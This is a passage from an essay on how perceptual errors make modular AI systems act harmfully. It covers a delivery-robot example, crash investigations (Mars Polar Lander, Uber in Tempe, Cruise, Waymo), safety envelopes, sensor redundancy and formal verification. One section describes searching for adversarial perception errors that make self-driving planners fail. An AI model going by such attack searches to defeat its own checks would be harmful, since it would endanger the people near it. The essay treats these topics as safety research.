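Sometimes a log entry contains a clue to the error, such as a bag length of 1.6 metres, which an alert reader might question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people that investigated something close to whether people notice such clues.

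In one experiment, participants estimated the selling prices of apartments, most of them with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone with the model received the same predictions, but only some could see how it weighted each feature. The last two apartments were odd, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see a simple model's weights were better at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the weights made people less likely to correct its mistakes on the odd apartments.

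The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out the unusual cases, and seeing the weights was then essentially no longer a disadvantage. People also corrected the visible model better when they had to write down their own estimate first.

These participants were members of the public, and the information about the apartments was true, so the results are only indirect evidence about engineers reading a robot's log. Still, they give reason to doubt that showing people how a system works is enough for them to notice its mistakes. The robot's makers would probably gain more from a log that flags every bag longer than a metre than from one that lists everything.

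### The premises of the argument

The argument from perceptual error, in reconstruction, has four premises:

1. The planner has access to the world only through the world model.
2. Perception will sometimes put false statements into the world model.
3. Some of those statements will make a harmful action look best.
4. Because the perception module is opaque, nobody can say in advance when this will happen.

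The conclusion is that the system will sometimes do harm in ways that nobody expected, however readable its planner is.

The first premise is true of the basic delivery robot but not of every design, since builders can add a sensor or a limit that acts on the motors directly. The robot can also use new sensor readings to correct itself before it reaches the coat. Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. ISO's standard states as a general matter that the scene a vehicle or a human driver perceives is incomplete, inaccurate and possibly wrong.

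The third needs more care, because many perceptual errors make no difference to what a system does. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) works out which ones matter for a planner that compares expected results. Adapted to the robot, the calculation starts from the difference in expected cost between its two options:

$$D = \sum_s q(s)\,\big[C(s,\text{push}) - C(s,\text{round})\big]$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability that the world model gives to each state. The robot pushes when $D$ is negative. An error in perception changes $q(s)$ by some amount $\Delta q(s)$, and so changes $D$ by

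$$\Delta D = \sum_s \Delta q(s)\,\big[C(s,\text{push}) - C(s,\text{round})\big]$$

A perceptual error changes the robot's choice only if $\Delta D$ is large enough to change the sign of $D$. If the robot mistakes a blue bag for a black one, the bracket is the same for both and $\Delta D$ is zero. If it mistakes a bag for a person, $D$ rises and the robot takes a needless detour. An error can also favour the right action. For example, if a robot underestimates its miss rate in dim light, overestimating how many people lie on floors helps offset that mistake. In good light $D$ is about −2.9, so the probability of a person would have to rise from 0.2% to 0.5% to stop the robot pushing.

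Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plans are possible, which is safest or which the planner selects. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on the planner and the situation as well as the error. Misjudging a bag's position by half a metre has no effect in the middle of a lobby, but beside a glass door it can determine whether the glass breaks.

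Standard measures of perception can therefore be a poor guide to danger. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes a search for perceptual errors that would make a modular self-driving system fail in simulation. The search found them in a number of driving situations, and the errors looked harmless by common measures of perception. Since the researchers went looking for these errors, their success shows that such errors exist and leaves open how often a real camera would produce one. *EMPERROR* aims to narrow that gap by looking for the worst errors that a particular detector might plausibly make in a given scene. (A planner that searches through many plans can come across such errors without anyone's help, a problem that gets worse with more capable systems.)

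So the third premise is sound if it means that some perceptual errors lead to unexpected behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect that most do.

### Wrong goals and missing concepts

When a robot pushes a person, the cause may be something other than its camera. Even in good light, the delivery robot pushes 20 people for every 10,000 objects, although its planner has the right probabilities. Many people would say that the makers chose the wrong penalties. They set 1,000 for pushing a person and 5 for a detour, which treats one pushed person as equal to 200 short delays. If they raised the penalty for pushing a person above about 2,400, the robot would go round everything in good light too.

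A robot with a wrong goal can misbehave even if its perception is perfect. Yang and colleagues mention a robot that is rewarded for moving a box and knocks over a vase because the reward ignores damage. One way to tell a wrong goal from a perceptual error is to imagine replacing the perception module with one that makes no mistakes. The robot with the vase would behave just as badly, but the delivery robot would stop pushing people, even though its penalties would be as questionable as before. The delivery robot's accidents require both the false label and the low penalty for harm, so correcting either would prevent most of them.

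Readable modules help much more with wrong goals than with false perceptions. *Constructability*, the post in which Segerie and Gédéon proposed building AI systems from plain code, argues that if such a system started farming cobras instead of capturing them, people could see it. That seems right for a modest system with an explicit goal. Anyone can read the 1,000 in the delivery robot's cost module and object to it. But the robot's code doesn't record that there is a person under the coat, so reviewing the code could not reveal the false label.

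A missing concept is a different problem. Suppose a guide dog is asleep in the corridor. The robot's perception module can only label things "bag" or "person", so it has no correct label for the dog, and more training on bags and people would not provide one. The makers have to add a label for dogs and set a penalty for pushing one. ISO's standard similarly distinguishes inadequate perception, as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes, from a gap in the specification, as when a car can't handle an unusual road sign because nobody included that sign.

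Investigators often can't tell which of these has happened. Wang and colleagues propose tracing each failure to the earliest point where something relevant to safety went wrong, but they note that a collision alone does not identify that point. Investigators need records of what the sensors received, what the system inferred, which plans it compared and what the motors did. A modular system can keep most of these records in a form that people can read.

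### Unexpected and harmful behaviour

The argument's conclusion combines two properties that often occur separately. According to *What is SOTIF*, a guide from the engineering software maker Ansys, ISO's standard sorts driving situations into four areas by whether they are safe or unsafe and whether they are known or unknown.

The delivery robot's behaviour can be harmful or harmless, and expected or unexpected. If it stops every afternoon at four o'clock because of a patch of sunlight, that is unexpected but harmless. If the makers have measured the 10% miss rate and calculated its effect, they know that the robot will push about 20 people in 10,000 encounters with objects, which is harmful but expected. Pushing people in dim light is harmful and unexpected until someone tests the robot with the lights off, after which it is harmful but expected. Much of the work under the standard is finding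 unknown dangers so that engineers can address them.

An unsafe action does not always cause an injury. Yang and colleagues point out that a check may detect the error, a person may step in, or the system may recover in time. A push from a slow robot with weak motors might wake a sleeping person without injuring them.

### Do understood machines make the same mistakes?

The most serious objection is that the argument proves too much, because its first three premises apply to an old thermostat just as they do to the delivery robot. The thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and a switch that turns off the heating, and an engineer understands all of it. If someone hangs it above a reading lamp, then on a winter evening the lamp warms the strip, the thermostat turns off the heating, and the room goes cold. The thermostat's percept is false, and its action is right for that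 percept but wrong for the room.

If perceptual error makes opaque systems dangerous, it apparently makes transparent systems dangerous too, and also people, who sometimes misidentify objects. Replacing the robot's perception network with readable code would not help if the code mislabelled people more often. Segerie and Gédéon's readable flower detector made three times as many mistakes as an ordinary network. A robot with similar perception might be easier to understand but push more people.

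Defenders of the argument can reply that the fourth premise is the one that concerns opacity. Someone who understands the thermostat can predict, before it is installed, that a nearby lamp will make it always read too high and leave the room cold. The tree detector that looks for green pixels also makes many mistakes, but someone who understands it knows to expect them in winter. Nobody could have worked out from the weights of the robot's perception network that its miss rate would rise from 10% to 60% when half the lights went off. On this view, understanding a system need not make its errors rarer, but it helps people predict when they will occur and what will follow.

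The reply is good, though it applies differently to the two halves of that prediction. Working out what follows from an error depends on the planner, the costs and the rules in the world model, which are all readable in the delivery robot. An engineer can calculate that pushing stops being the better choice once the miss rate exceeds about 24%:

$$\frac{0.02\,m}{0.02\,m + 0.98 \times 0.99} = \frac{5}{1000} \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 0.24$$

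She can now check whether the perception module ever misses more than 24% of people in the places where the robot works. If the robot instead used a single network to turn pixels directly into wheel movements, its makers would have no such threshold to calculate. They would have to stage encounters with people and watch what the robot did. This advantage is a partial reply to the argument against modular design.

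Predicting when errors will occur is harder, because it depends on the perception module. Testing would have caught the problem with dim light, but the errors *EMPERROR* describes are particular to each detector and often depend on how a scene is arranged, such as which objects are near one another and where they are on the map. A miss rate measured in one corridor may not hold in another with the same lighting. The makers could fit a light meter and store a separate miss rate for dim conditions, but only because somebody had thought of dim light. If the network also failed on people wearing reflective jackets, the meter would not help, and the planner would keep using the miss rate stored for that light level.

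## Accidents in systems with readable modules

People who can read a system's modules have a chance to foresee its perceptual errors, as an engineer could with the thermostat above the lamp. Accident investigations show how this has worked out in practice for a spacecraft that ran on hand-written software and for two self-driving cars whose modules exchanged data on tracked objects and predicted paths. In all three cases, a false entry in the machine's world model led, or probably led, to an action that its makers had not intended.

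### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators had no record of its last minutes. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and its review board still saw "little doubt about the probable cause", according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). While the lander was still descending, its software had probably registered a touchdown and switched off the engines.

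The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of the first leg touching the ground, because continued thrust could tip the lander over. A magnetic sensor in each of the three legs signalled contact, and the software read each sensor 100 times a second. If a sensor was on for two readings in a row, the software set a variable for that leg to TRUE, meaning "landed". The software could not act on these variables until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres.

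The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the movement usually made the sensors give a brief false signal. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software recorded a touchdown and never cleared the record. At 40 metres the software checked for broken sensors by looking for any that were still on. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed the check. The software was now allowed to act on the recorded touchdown. It would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 20 metres per second.

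Whether this happened on a given descent depended on how long the false signal lasted. The readings were 10 milliseconds apart, so if a signal of $d$ milliseconds began at a random moment, the chance that it covered two readings was

$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & d < 10 \\ (d-10)/10 & 10 \le d < 20 \\ 1 & d \ge 20 \end{cases}$$

Engineers later unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, at the temperatures expected on Mars. The signals from its three legs lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 in another. A signal from one leg was enough to stop the engines, so the signals in either test would have caused a crash during a real landing.

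The investigators had no recorded data and could not rule out other causes, but they had the software and could follow every step from the false signal to the shutdown. Finding the cause this way would be much harder if a large neural network had made the decision.

Readable code did much less to prevent the accident. The fix was a single line that set the variable back to FALSE before each check, and JPL lists several occasions when engineers might have noticed it was missing. On 16 June 1997, a test of the legs showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers met to review the touchdown code, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was absent and nobody discussed the signals. The software specification omitted a requirement to ignore the sensors until the lander was near the ground. In June 1998, the team unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but the sensors were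 wired incorrectly. The team corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

Shortly before the landing, a group of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. After the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, described the software to them, they had no concerns. An engineer later found the fault by accident while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown button too early, let go when he noticed his mistake, and was surprised when the engines shut down anyway.

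The lander had no opaque module, so its loss supports the objection that machines people understand make perceptual errors too. The loss also shows a limit to the reply that understanding lets people predict such errors. To predict this one, somebody had to know both that the sensors gave false signals and that the code would store them, but different people knew these two things. Similarly, nobody on the Ariane 5 project compared the old software's limits with the new rocket's flight path.

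### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described in detail what the car's modules had output in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its perception module tracked each object and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A prediction module then estimated the object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal of objects with that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would usually continue along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner changed the car's speed or direction.

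Uber's design also included a rule that if an object's label changed, the prediction module stopped using the object's earlier positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the module treated them as stationary. The woman was walking steadily from the left side of the road towards the car's lane, and the system recorded the following:

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
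|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
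| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The planner prepared to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The system then detected an emergency, but it was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. By the end of the delay, the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented the collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

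Uber's limits allowed a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to reach. From 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and ignoring any delay in the brakes themselves, the car needed about

$$20 \times 1.4 - \frac{5 \times 1.4^3}{6} + \frac{(20-4.9)^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 42 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. It was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If the prediction module had estimated by then that she would keep walking, the planner could have stopped the car in time.

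The sensors detected the pedestrian throughout, and a wrong label need not have been fatal, because a bicycle that had been moving sideways across the road for three seconds would have been just as good a reason to brake. The changing labels were dangerous because of the rule at the interface between perception and prediction, which made the errors what Wang and colleagues call "decision-critical".

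Because the system recorded its labels and predicted paths, the investigators could trace the failure to a tenth of a second and identify the rule behind it. Uber then changed the system so that an object keeps its history when its label changes. The timeline doesn't show what in the sensor data caused each new label. Part of the cause was that the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, just as the delivery robot had no label for a guide dog.

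Both faults could have been found without an accident. Someone reading the design could have asked how the system would handle a person whose label kept changing. Uber's test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but this gave little protection against an unusual combination of circumstances.

The NTSB named the human operator in the driver's seat, rather than the perceptual errors, as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone from six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risk and supervising its operators poorly. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber knew that its system was unfinished and relied on the operator to catch the system's mistakes, so the perceptual errors became fatal only because that safeguard also failed.

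### San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her at 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. Almost immediately, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) published the investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The published version has many redactions but describes separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, of which the prediction module was a deep neural network. Another system detected collisions and chose how the car should respond. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, and to pull over after some less serious collisions.

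Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked objects detected little more than the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The collision system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but someone had mislabelled the edge of that lane on the map, so the system did not treat it as an acceptable place to stop. If either the impact record or the map label had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

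| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The collision system records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | The system detects that the wheels are turning unequally and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stopped because the pedestrian's body was making a wheel slip, not because any module had registered that she was there. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the perception module briefly detected them but did not label or track them.

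In this case the wrong position caused the harm. The label made no difference to what the car did after the collision, because the system responded the same way to everything that was not a vehicle. In Tempe the system located the pedestrian correctly at each moment but kept changing her label. A test that scored only labels, or only positions, would have missed one of these two failures.

Engineers disagree about whether the car should have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her completely only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, at about the moment she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts more weight on the preceding seconds. The pedestrian had first walked across the Cruise car's lane, and the car sped up by about 13 km/h as she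 crossed because its prediction module estimated that she would be gone when it arrived. Another car then hit her a few feet away, and the Cruise car's system lost track of her.

Exponent's conclusion about the first impact seems fair, since avoiding it at that late stage required an instant reaction. But nearly five seconds before the impact, the system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. The planner didn't use this information because it compared each path only with the car's own. An engineer who had looked at the predictions at that moment could have seen the danger.

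Exponent and Koopman agree that an alert human driver would not have driven on after the impact. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the accident. The modules worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers.

Readable records help regulators only if the company that holds them is willing to explain them. Exponent reconstructed the Cruise accident frame by frame with a tool that Cruise had built to display its cars' data, and Cruise had a complete video within five hours. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. In most of those meetings, Cruise staff relied on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it themselves, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's permit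 three weeks later.

Cruise recalled the software with this flaw in 950 vehicles, according to the road safety regulator NHTSA. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise warned that a car might pull over after hitting any pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

### Waymo's record

The robotaxi company Waymo has a far longer record than Uber or Cruise had, but its system is a less clear example of readable modules because it is mostly learned and only partly modular and readable. Waymo's December 2025 blog post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large learned model that combines the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate layer that checks that path. The parts of the model pass on some data that people can read, such as objects and lanes, and learned numbers with no plain meaning. Developers can also train the parts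 together.

Waymo's record is therefore better evidence that an opaque system need not be dangerous than it is for any claim about readable modules. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

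The same month, regulators took Waymo's cars off California's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. Another tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November and called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them but continued to operate on city streets. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car collided with anything.

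Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

The news reports describe what the cars did on the freeway, not what their modules output. The perception module might have missed the cones, or it might have detected them without recognising that they closed the lane. The planner might have chosen badly even with a correct picture of the road. Until Waymo or a regulator publishes the cause, these incidents are evidence of unexpected behaviour but not specifically of perceptual error.

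They do show two problems with relying on a fleet's record. The three entries into one closure were probably not independent, since the cars share software. The mistake also came back after Waymo had taken corrective steps following similar incidents in May, and Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. The engineers who added one line to the touchdown code could read the new version and see that the fault was gone, but developers who find a fault in a learned module have to retrain it and test whether the fault remains.

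A good average can easily coexist with such failures. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, that Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous as human drivers there, and that they have 18% of the human crash rate everywhere else. If human drivers crash equally often on every mile, the overall rate relative to theirs is

$$0.9999 \times 0.18 + 0.0001 \times 10 \approx 0.181$$

The reduction in crashes would fall from 82% to 81.9%, a difference too small to notice in the published figure. The average is probably more important to a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver, but a road worker inside the closure has more reason to care about the exception.

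### What the accidents can show about other systems

After an accident, investigators can start from the moment of harm and work backwards through the log until they reach a false entry. Engineers who read a design in advance face thousands of possible combinations of sensor errors, rules and circumstances, and they don't know which will matter. This is probably the main reason readable interfaces helped to explain the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco but did not prevent them.

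This comparison is somewhat unfair to readable design, because when an engineer spots a dangerous rule by reading it and corrects it, there is no accident to report. The three investigations show that people can fail to foresee an error even when modules are readable, but they don't show how often reading the modules prevents one. None of the investigations involved a car that used a single network from pixels to steering, so they can't show whether such a car would have done better or worse.

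The harm in each case was local. NASA lost a spacecraft and its two small companion probes, and investigators could not explain why the probes failed. One pedestrian died and another suffered severe injuries. A car can injure only people near it, and its planner chooses among a few kinds of action, such as steering and braking. Regulators could take a whole fleet off the road while engineers looked for the fault.

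Some of these conditions would not hold for an AI system that could write and run software, move money or send instructions to other machines. A mistake could affect people far away before anyone noticed it, and switching the system off would not necessarily undo what it had done. Waymo can also compare its cars' rate of harm per mile with that of human drivers on similar roads, but there is no similar unit for running a company or a laboratory. A low rate of harm per mile is therefore good evidence that a robotaxi is safe on familiar streets, but very weak evidence that a general system with a wider choice of actions would be safe.

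## Whether limits and checks can contain a perceptual error

In Tempe, the last defence against a perceptual error was a person who was supposed to watch the road. Engineers can also build defences into the machine. Some limit what the machine can do, regardless of what its perception module outputs, while others try to catch a false output before the planner acts on it. A defence that relies on perception can fail because of a perceptual error.

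### Safety envelopes

The usual design for a safety envelope is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which nobody needs to understand fully, runs the machine most of the time. A simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly can do something limited and safe, such as braking to a halt. A switch monitors the machine and puts the simple controller in charge while it can still prevent harm. Sha's best-known example was the Boeing 777, which kept a simpler controller based on the older 747 in reserve.

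For the delivery robot, the switch would have to start the brakes as soon as

$$d \le v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $d$ is the distance to a stationary obstacle, $v$ the robot's speed, $\tau$ its reaction time and $b$ its braking deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the distance is 0.9 metres. However bad the planner's decisions are, the robot stops in time if the switch and brakes work and $d$ is correct. If the range sensor reads 30 centimetres too far, the robot starts braking too late and hits the obstacle at about 0.95 metres per second.

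This envelope would also stop the robot from pushing cartons, which its owners want it to do. To allow that, the switch would have to know which obstacles are cartons, and would then depend on the same labels as the planner. Limits differ greatly in how much they need to sense:

| Limit | What it needs to sense | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum motor force, set by the hardware | Nothing | No perceptual error |
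| Maximum speed | Wheel speed | A faulty wheel sensor |
| Stopping on contact | Pressure on a bumper | Contact above or below the bumper |
| Keeping away from stairs | The robot's position | A wrong position or map |
| Keeping a distance from all objects | Range | Glass, or an object below the beam |
| Keeping a distance from people | Range and a label | Any error in either |

The limits near the top are the most dependable and the least precise. A force cap has to suit the most fragile thing the robot might push, so it also stops the robot from moving a heavy bag that it could move safely. The cap also doesn't make collisions gentle, because a moving robot has momentum. A 40-kilogram robot has 45 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres per second but only 5 at 0.5, so its makers would want a speed cap as well. With a cap of 0.5 metres per second, each trip would take three times as long.

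Even a limit that doesn't depend on perception covers only the harms its designers thought of, so the capped robot could still block a fire exit.

### Redundant sensors

A second sensor can detect what the first one misses. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1% of people, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only 0.01% of the time. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the general rule that two independent components that each fail at most once in $n$ trials fail together at most once in $n^2$. One of its examples is a self-driving car that looks for objects with lidar, cameras and radar.

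Real sensors are seldom fully independent. A dark coat reflects little light to a camera and little laser light to a scanner. Safety engineers call something that makes several parts fail together a common cause. If $p$ is each sensor's miss rate and $\beta$ the share of misses that come from a common cause, the chance that both miss is about

$$\beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^2$$

If each sensor misses 1% of people and a tenth of those misses share a cause, the chance that both sensors miss the same person is 0.1% plus 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the chance if their misses were independent. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness would only reduce the figure to 0.10%. The makers would gain more from a sensor that fails in different conditions, such as a thermal camera, which works with the lights off.

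Developing components separately doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, perhaps because parts of the task were hard for everyone. Two perception networks trained on similar photographs may likewise make the same mistakes. The Ariane rocket's two units were an extreme case because they ran identical software.

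The makers must also decide what the robot does when its sensors disagree. If it treats an object as a person whenever either sensor reports one, it misses fewer people but has more false alarms. If each of two sensors mistakes 2% of bags for people, the robot would make needless detours around up to 4% of bags. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms, so people may switch off a defence that produces many of them.

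### Stopping when unsure

A perception network can attach a confidence score to each label, and developers could program the robot not to push anything when the score is low. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. Developers can measure calibration only in the conditions they test. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, many machine learning methods tend to be confidently wrong in new situations. The robot might therefore push something in the dim corridor because the network gave it a wrong label with a high score.

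When the robot does detect its own uncertainty, it needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually fine in an office corridor, but it is dangerous for a car on a railway crossing, and a spacecraft coming in to land can't stop in mid-air.

Choosing a safe response may also depend on the perception that is in doubt. The Cruise car pulled over, which would have been reasonable if the impact had been on its side.

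Stopping can also cause trouble when many machines do it at once, even if one stopped machine would be only a minor nuisance. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars waited at dark traffic lights for remote staff to confirm what they should do, which added to the traffic jams.

### A proof about a taxiing aircraft

Tests bound the failure rate in conditions like those tested, while a formal proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including untested ones. Researchers have applied formal methods to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller steers. As in the delivery robot, an opaque perception module passes its estimates to a readable controller.

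The network has 24 layers, and proving anything about its response to every possible image would be extremely hard. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided the problem by replacing the camera and network with a table of error rates. They sorted positions into five categories and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose true categories they knew, and counted its answers. For headings, the results were:

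| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this table and a similar one for position with the controller's rules and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculated the chance that the aircraft would end up more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turned more than 35 degrees from it, within a given number of steps. The method doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and the table stays the same size however large the network is.

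The first two steps are simple enough to work out by hand. The aircraft starts on the line and points straight ahead. The published error rates imply a 26.6% chance that the controller wrongly steers right. The aircraft then points right, and there is a 3.7% chance that the controller steers right again and takes it past the limit:

$$0.266 \times 0.037 \approx 1.0\%$$

That figure would be alarming for a real aircraft, but much of it comes from the crude model, in which one wrong decision moves the aircraft a whole category. The method is more useful for comparing designs.

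Păsăreanu and colleagues made such a comparison with a run-time guard, which checks for patterns of neuron activity that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and heading accuracy on the accepted images was 76%, up from 70%. With the guard, the same hand calculation gives a 0.4% chance of turning too far in the first two steps, less than half the earlier figure. But about two thirds of the images with a wrong heading estimate still passed the check.

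The researchers also found that the system would very rarely abort, but their model treats each new image as independent of the last. On that assumption, the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, one failed image would probably be followed by another, just as repeated photographs of the coat would probably all produce the label "bag". Real aborts would therefore be more common than the model predicts.

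Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their main assumptions are that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. The delivery robot's 10% miss rate depended on the same assumptions, which failed when half the lights went off. The researchers also calculated margins of error for their results, but excluded any mistake that never occurred in the images. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.14%. Two hours of computing was not enough to calculate these margins for a horizon beyond four steps.

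Changing the images can change whether the aircraft passes a test. *SAVER* (2024), which presents tools for checking neural networks by sampling, describes a simulation in which the researchers added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres from the line and taxied for 100 metres. It did not meet the researchers' requirement of at least a 90% chance of finishing within 1 metre of the line. This requirement is much stricter than staying within 8 metres, so the result doesn't mean that the aircraft would have left the taxiway.

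One remedy is to search for conditions in which the network fails and then retrain it. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, did this in a flight simulator and eliminated several kinds of failure. The retrained network needs a new table of error rates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to start from the rest of the system and work out what the perception network must get right for the aircraft to stay safe. The engineer who calculated that the robot could tolerate a miss rate of 24% did something similar.

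### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of reasoning to very capable AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model or a bound on the probability that it does. The people checking the AI use this world model, which need not be the one the AI plans with.

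They argue that people should demand such guarantees for dangerous systems, as they do for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They give the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal's guarantee would hold even if nobody could interpret the AI itself. People would instead have to trust the world model, and should ideally be able to read it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of providing a world model from level 0 to level 5. At level 1, the world model is a trained black box. At level 3, human experts have fully audited it, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. The hardware cap on the robot's motor force comes close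 to level 5, at least while the hardware works.

Many people object that a proof of this kind is about the world model, and the world may be different. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model will contain errors and want the guarantee to allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for $n$ steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

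$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the error rate $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed chance of safety over 10,000 steps is only 37%. A 99% guarantee requires an error rate of about one in a million. The true chance of safety may be much higher, since many errors do no harm, but the proof doesn't show that. Someone also has to establish $\varepsilon$, which for a perception module means measuring error rates in conditions that may later change.

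For parts of the world that nobody can predict precisely, such as human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possibilities and proving that the AI is safe under all of them. This makes an error less likely, but the larger the set, the fewer actions the verifier can approve.

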